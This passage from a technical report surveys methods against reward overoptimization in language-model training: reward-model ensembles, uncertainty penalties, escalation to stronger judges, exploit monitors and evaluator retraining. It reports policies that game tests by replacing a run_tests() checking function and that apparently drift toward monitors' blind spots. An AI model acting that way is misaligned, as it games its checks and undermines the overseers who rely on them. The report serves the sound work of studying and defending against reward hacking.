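| Repeated scores, stated ranges | Some, mainly costly errors | None | Any that the evaluator doubts |
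| Distance from starting outputs | Unfamiliar outputs | Unfamiliar outputs | Good answers of a new kind |
| Stress test | Errors that depend on form | Errors that depend on form | Good answers whose form raised the score |
| Language-model detector | Recognisable exploits | Recognisable exploits, unless it shares the blind spot | Honest work that looks suspicious |

SimHack and importance sampling estimate how common exploits are or will become, so they don't flag individual outputs. Their estimates can include cases where the evaluator is confident but wrong, but only because a separate checker has already identified the exploits.

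Suppose a judge always gives two answers a 98% probability of being correct, but only one is correct. Any rule based on the judge's scores, stated ranges or repeated verdicts will flag both or neither. Telling the answers apart requires evidence that doesn't share the judge's mistake, such as hidden tests, an answer key, a trial in the real environment or a person with access to the facts. A second model may make the same mistake, as GPT-4o-mini did when it missed the harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed.

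Independent checks are usually expensive, and a developer looking for confident errors can't use the evaluator's uncertainty to choose which outputs to check. The developer can instead check a random sample of the outputs that the evaluator is confident about. If 5% of these are wrong, 100 checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one error. If only one in a thousand is wrong, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 checks. A clean sample from early in training is also weak evidence about later steps, because an exploit that is rare at first can become dominant within a few hundred steps.

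## Training methods that account for the evaluator's uncertainty

Developers can use an evaluator's uncertainty to change the reward, as well as to decide which outputs to check. Most methods that change the reward are forms of pessimism, which lowers the scores of outputs the evaluator is uncertain about. Escalation instead replaces those scores with a stronger judge's verdict.

### Combining the scores of several reward models

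Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of turning the scores R₁, …, R_k of k reward models into one reward:

mean: R̄ = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

minimum: min(R₁, …, R_k)

variance penalty: R̄ − λ · (average of (Rᵢ − R̄)²)

Suppose an ensemble has ten members. Eight give a suspect answer a score of 4, and two give it −1. Five give an ordinary good answer 1.8, and the other five give it 2.2. A third answer is wrong, but all ten members give it a 4.

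| Answer | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect, two members object | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary and good | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Wrong, no member objects | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks the suspect answer above the good one because eight high scores outweigh two low ones. The minimum reverses that order. The variance penalty does too, but only if λ is above about 0.25, since the suspect answer's variance is 4. Doubling every score would double the mean and quadruple the variance, so λ has to suit the scale of the scores. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty affects the answer that every member overrates.

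Taking the minimum score across an ensemble has no separate setting to tune, but the rule becomes more pessimistic as members are added. If members' scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

### The 2023 results and a newer test

Coste and colleagues copied the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues with small open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their main reward models 44 million, and their gold model 7 billion. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. In half the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

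With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the variance penalty did not lead to overoptimization, but the mean did when some labels were wrong. All three rules gave higher final gold scores than the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with almost no loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

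When the policy trained on the mean, disagreement between ensemble members, measured as variance, nearly tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it rose by only about 20% in the noisy case. The increase without the penalty is further evidence that ordinary training drifts toward disagreement, since the policy received only one number per answer and the mean does not reward disagreement.

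The gains were much smaller when Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested the same rules with larger models. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on human preferences and used them to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o-mini then compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's:

| Reward | Training steps before the win rate peaked | Peak win rate |
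|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| Probabilistic reward model | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline by 256 steps, but only the minimum reached a higher peak than the single reward model, by just 1.2 points. An ensemble may therefore be more useful for protecting against training for too long than for getting a better policy. All the recorded steps are multiples of 64, so steps 896 and 960 may be consecutive evaluations.

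### Cheaper estimates of doubt

An ensemble of full reward models multiplies the memory and compute needed for training. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. All members share one network with weights W, and member i adds a small correction, the product of two thin matrices, so that its weights are W + BᵢAᵢ. Five members together train only 1.25% as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter model they share. The reward is

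R̄ − λ · (u − ū),

where u is the standard deviation of the members' scores and ū is its average over answers seen so far.

Ensemble members that share nearly all their weights tend to agree too much. With ordinary low-rank members, uncertainty rose quickly early in training, while answers were still improving, and then differed little between good answers and overoptimized ones. Zhai and colleagues added a training term that makes the members' Aᵢ matrices differ more, and uncertainty then rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting version. Training on the mean reward from these more diverse members still led to overoptimization. In a summarisation task with a gold reward model, adding the uncertainty penalty stopped the decline in gold reward across four random seeds.

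A single reward model can also supply an estimate. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the list of numbers, e, from which the reward model's last layer computes an answer's score. Their uncertainty is

U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where M adds up e eᵀ over all the answers in the training comparisons, plus a small constant matrix. This has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, but it measures how poorly the reward model's own training data cover an answer. The developer computes M⁻¹ once, so each new estimate is cheap. In a gold experiment with Llama models, U rose along with the gap between proxy and gold scores. An ensemble of three smaller reward models, with roughly the same total size, tracked the gap less well, especially in summarisation.

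Their training method, AdvPO, is also less pessimistic than a penalty on each answer. Suppose a reward model may give length too much or too little weight. The first error would overrate long answers by a point, and the second would overrate short answers by a point. A separate worst case for each answer subtracts a point from all of them, although no single error could overrate both kinds. AdvPO instead looks for the one set of last-layer weights, φ, that would be worst for the policy as a whole:

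maximise over π the minimum over plausible φ of E[r_φ(x, y)] − E[r_φ(x, y₀)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y₀ is an acceptable reference answer. Subtracting its score means that an error which overrates both answers equally costs the policy nothing.

GPT-4 and human labellers together compared the resulting policies. AdvPO beat ordinary training in 31% of dialogue comparisons and lost 20%, with ties in the rest. In summarisation it won 75% and lost 18%, but much of that lead came from its use of reference answers. When ordinary training used them too, the lead shrank to 55% against 39%. AdvPO also beat policies trained with low-rank ensembles, winning 65.5% of dialogue comparisons and 84% of summarisation comparisons.

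Sun and colleagues' probabilistic reward model gives each answer a normal distribution of possible scores, with mean μ and spread s. It trains on ordinary comparisons by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over the possible scores of both answers. To measure doubt, it calculates how much two answers' distributions overlap:

B = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))).

An answer's uncertainty u is its average overlap with the policy's recent answers, and the reward is μ − λu. Training with this measure gave the highest win rate in the table. The measure was also higher for mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than for familiar chat, while a five-member ensemble showed about the same uncertainty for all of them.

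However, the formula also reduces the uncertainty penalty for answers with unusually high scores. If recent answers all have the same mean and a spread of 1, a new answer with the same distribution has an overlap of 1. If its mean is 4 points higher, the overlap falls to 0.14, and with the λ of 10 used in training, its penalty drops from 10 to 1.4. This advantage fades once many recent answers score equally high. In practice the overlap worked better than subtracting s directly, but the formula offers little protection when the reward model gives an extreme score with low uncertainty.

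### Penalising unfamiliar answers in best-of-n selection

Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes reward an agent for visiting states that a network predicts badly, because a large prediction error suggests that the state is new. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reverse the sign. They train a small network P to predict the reward model's internal representation T of typical answers, then select the candidate with the highest value of

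r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

The predictor learned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers to school arithmetic problems, without any labels. The table gives accuracy at the best n and then at n = 512:

| Selection by | School arithmetic | Harder mathematics | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
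| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On the two harder test sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, because the reward model had become so misleading that using its score at all reduced accuracy.

In one example, an answer to a problem about laundry halved the wrong person's load and ignored the required format. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the missing format probably made the answer unfamiliar. A wrong answer in the usual format might avoid the penalty, particularly if the starting model often makes that mistake, because the predictor would have learned to reproduce it.

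The predictor also has to be imperfect. Larger predictors matched the reward model's representation more closely, but they also predicted unfamiliar answers well, so final accuracy was 78–80%, compared with 81–82% for simpler predictors. These experiments only selected among answers from a fixed policy, so they don't show whether a policy trained on this score would find wrong answers that are familiar in form.

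### What pessimism costs

*A variance penalty can also penalise good answers that are unfamiliar.* If the eight high scores in the first example were right and the two low ones wrong, the penalty would be the same. Zhai and colleagues argue that their penalty may be too conservative with good answers just outside the training data, but they didn't measure this effect. They found that the penalty lowered the proxy score while raising the gold score, and suggest that the policy was exploring less. The harm was more extreme in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where the policy failed to learn a stable strategy with λ at 50 instead of 10. In summarisation, AdvPO, which is less pessimistic, beat a penalty on each answer by 67% to 30%, but only AdvPO had the reference answers, so its milder pessimism may explain little of that difference.

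*Noise on familiar answers enters the reward.* *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* gives an example in which ten identically trained reward models gave widely varying scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. In Coste and colleagues' runs, noisy labels raised the variance between ensemble members before the policy had learned anything. Reversing more labels, up to half of them, also raised the probabilistic reward model's uncertainty. An uncertainty penalty therefore lowers the policy's reward partly because annotators were inconsistent, which is little evidence of whether an answer is out-of-distribution. These studies measured the noise but not how much it harms the final policy.

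A small ensemble gives a noisy estimate of uncertainty. With five members and normally distributed scores, the measured variance has a standard deviation of about 70% of its average, even if every answer is equally uncertain. Since the ensemble stays fixed, a policy could learn to favour answers on which the five members happen to agree, and the optimizer's curse would then affect the penalty as well.

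*The pressure moves to confident errors.* This claim rests mostly on the argument that a disagreement penalty makes errors with low disagreement relatively more rewarding, as the table of ten-member scores shows. The habits that Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles encouraged show that policies do exploit shared errors. The claim also fits Coste and colleagues' finding that, without a KL penalty, overoptimization continued even though the variance penalty kept disagreement nearly flat. Neither result shows that the penalty made confident errors more common. A direct test would be to train policies with and without the penalty and count the bad answers that every member rates highly.

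Pessimism may still be worth these drawbacks because it lowers the risk of making the policy worse. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* leaves the reward unchanged and strengthens the KL penalty where the variance σ² is high, by multiplying the penalty's logarithm by σ². In a simulation with three options, one of them badly measured, this cut the chance of ending with a policy worse than the starting one from 39% to 0.15%. According to the paper, however, ignoring the variance may earn more reward when the estimated rewards happen to be accurate.

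### Sending doubtful comparisons to a stronger judge

Escalating uncertain cases to a stronger judge avoids the main drawback of pessimism, because a good but unfamiliar answer can still earn a high reward if the judge rates it highly. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses a preference model that compares two answers at a time and estimates how poorly its training data cover the pair. The preference model's estimate is used unless this uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, in which case DeepSeek-R1 chooses a winner or a tie. Comparing pairs also avoids the spurious disagreement that arises when ensemble members add different constants to their scores.

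On RM-Bench, which tests whether evaluators put content above style, the preference model alone was right 68.0% of the time and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, 88.1%. Sending the judge the 44% of pairs that the preference model was most uncertain about gave 81.9%, while sending it the same number of pairs chosen at random gave 77.1%, so uncertainty was a useful guide. But nearly a third of the improvement possible from using the judge on every pair remained in the 56% that the preference model was more confident about.

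The effect on trained policies was smaller. The table gives results on two tests of open-ended answers, first with uncertainty-based escalation and then with random escalation:

| Judge calls | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 7.65 |
| 7,668; 7,523 | 28.9%; 26.5% | 7.65; 7.71 |
| 10,522; 10,854 | 28.9%; 27.7% | 7.63; 7.41 |
| 21,363; 20,474 | 29.8%; 28.5% | 7.71; 7.45 |

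The run with the most targeted calls used them on 18.3% of pairs and raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 1.7 points. Two of the random runs did worse than using no judge, so either inconsistent grading harmed them or differences of about a point are within the noise.

A policy could adapt to this rule, since its own answers determine the uncertainty and the threshold is fixed. The paper doesn't test for this directly, but the indirect check described earlier, based on call counts, showed no sign of it.

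### Penalising or excluding flagged samples

Every method so far relies on measurable uncertainty in the evaluator's output. If a policy has tampered with a test program, the output has no such uncertainty, because it is "pass" every time. In December 2025, researchers compared defences for this situation using a separate monitor to look for exploits.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with the run_tests() loophole, which lets a policy replace the function that checks its work. The starting policy exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of answers. Without a defence, exploits became more common than correct answers within about 100 steps of GRPO in every run, and the trained policies exploited the loophole in 79% of test answers.

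The researchers then used the monitor's flags in two ways. A *penalty* subtracted from each flagged answer as much reward as a correct solution earns. *Exclusion*, which they call screening, left flagged answers out of the update. They ran each combination of monitor and defence three times.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty cut exploits to about 0% and exclusion cut them to 0.9%. Excluding an answer removes the reward for exploiting the loophole but doesn't discourage it. Answers that solved the problem correctly but also replaced the checking function still earned a reward. These answers became more common, which seems to have led to some real exploits.

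Less accurate monitors showed why the size of the penalty matters. A passing answer earned 3.5 points and a wrong but properly formatted one earned 0.5. When the monitor missed 10% of exploits and the penalty was 3, an exploit earned on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

That was still more than a wrong answer earned, and one of the three runs learned to exploit the loophole. A penalty above 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3, would have made exploits worth less than wrong answers. If a monitor misjudges 30% of exploits and 30% of honest answers, the penalty has to exceed 4.3. A correct solution would then earn about 2.2 points on average instead of 3.5.

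Overall accuracy didn't determine which monitors prevented exploitation. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, was only 80% accurate during training, but no run that penalized the answers it flagged learned the exploit. A Claude Haiku 4.5 judge was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85–95% of exploits. Penalizing the answers it flagged still gave some protection, but excluding them from training failed in two of three runs. False alarms did hurt programming ability, since policies trained with less accurate monitors were worse at it. At equal monitor accuracy, exclusion preserved about 2.3 points more of that ability than the penalty. But if a monitor excludes too many answers, the few remaining exploits can dominate an update.

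Policies also appeared to move toward the monitors' blind spots. In runs that learned the exploit, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one run, answers grew unusually long, and the Claude judge was less accurate on long answers. The numbers are too small to show that evading the monitor caused the change, and selection could produce it even if the policy had no information about the monitor.

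The researchers also tried *inoculation prompting*. They asked for the exploit during training and removed the request afterwards, hoping the policy would associate exploitation with the request and behave normally without it. The protection was modest and very uneven. In some runs the policy rarely exploited the loophole at test time, while in others it had learned the behaviour almost completely. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming ability the most.

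### Retraining the evaluator as the policy changes

The remaining option is to correct the evaluator. A developer collects the policy's new outputs, gets more trustworthy labels for some of them, retrains the evaluator and continues training the policy. If the new labels cover the outputs that the policy now favours, they reduce epistemic uncertainty where it matters most. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help when the evaluator is retrained this way. The escalation paper suggests using the stronger judge's verdicts as new training data but doesn't test this.

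The main difficulty is finding an exploit before the policy learns it. If an exploit makes up 0.1% of the policy's outputs, a random sample of 1,000 outputs to label will include about one example. Once the exploit reaches 20%, a sample of the same size will include about 200, but the policy will already have learned it. Choosing outputs by disagreement finds some errors sooner, such as the suspect answer that two of the ten ensemble members score low, but it gives the lowest priority to the answer that all ten overrate. Adversarial retraining avoids this delay by searching for errors deliberately, but it requires more training compute.

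In the clearest 2026 result, Jiang and colleagues' method, which retrains a robot simulator partway through, clearly beat one that trains its simulator only once, although a better video generator may explain some of the gain. For text, Tamber and colleagues' 2026 experiments reduced reward hacking by retraining reward models on several kinds of altered answers, but those answers didn't come from the policy during training. Neither result shows how many rounds of updating a language-model policy would need, or whether the errors it finds would become rarer or only different. They may only become different, as happened with KataGo, where each update defeated the known attack but left the program vulnerable to another.

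Developers who want to use these methods may have to build much of the tooling themselves. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 training frameworks and listed no mechanism in any of them for managing learned evaluators, a category that includes calibration and uncertainty. It did list mechanisms for managing programs that check answers in eight of the frameworks.

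### The methods compared

| Method | Error it addresses | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble minimum or variance penalty | Answers that only some reward models overrate | Stopped overoptimization in best-of-n selection | Shared errors; little gain in peak win rate with larger models |
| Low-rank ensemble | The same, with less memory | Penalty stopped the fall in gold score across four seeds | Members agree too much unless training separates them |
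| AdvPO | Answers that the training comparisons cover poorly | Won 55% to 39% in summarisation when both methods used reference answers | Errors in features that the reward model doesn't represent |
| Probabilistic reward model | Noisy or unfamiliar answers | Peak win rate of 54.7%, against 49.1% for a single reward model | Too large a penalty prevents learning; extreme scores can reduce the penalty |
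| Best-of-n with a familiarity penalty | Unfamiliar answers | Arithmetic accuracy of 81.1% at n = 512, against 71.5% without it | Mistakes that the starting policy often makes |
| Escalation | Errors that the evaluator doubts | 81.9% accuracy on RM-Bench, against 77.1% with random escalation | Confident errors don't reach the judge |
| Penalty on flagged samples | Exploits that a separate monitor recognises, even if the evaluator is sure | Exploits fell from 79% to about 0% with a perfect monitor | Missed exploits may still pay; false alarms punish honest work |
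| Exclusion of flagged samples | The same | Exploits fell to 0.9% with a perfect monitor | Related behaviour can spread; heavy exclusion leaves few samples |
| Inoculation prompting | Exploits that carry over to normal prompts | Low exploit rates in some runs | Very uneven results |
| Retraining the evaluator | Errors that the policy has already found | Higher success for robot policies, with a better simulator as another possible cause | New exploits; rare ones seldom receive labels |
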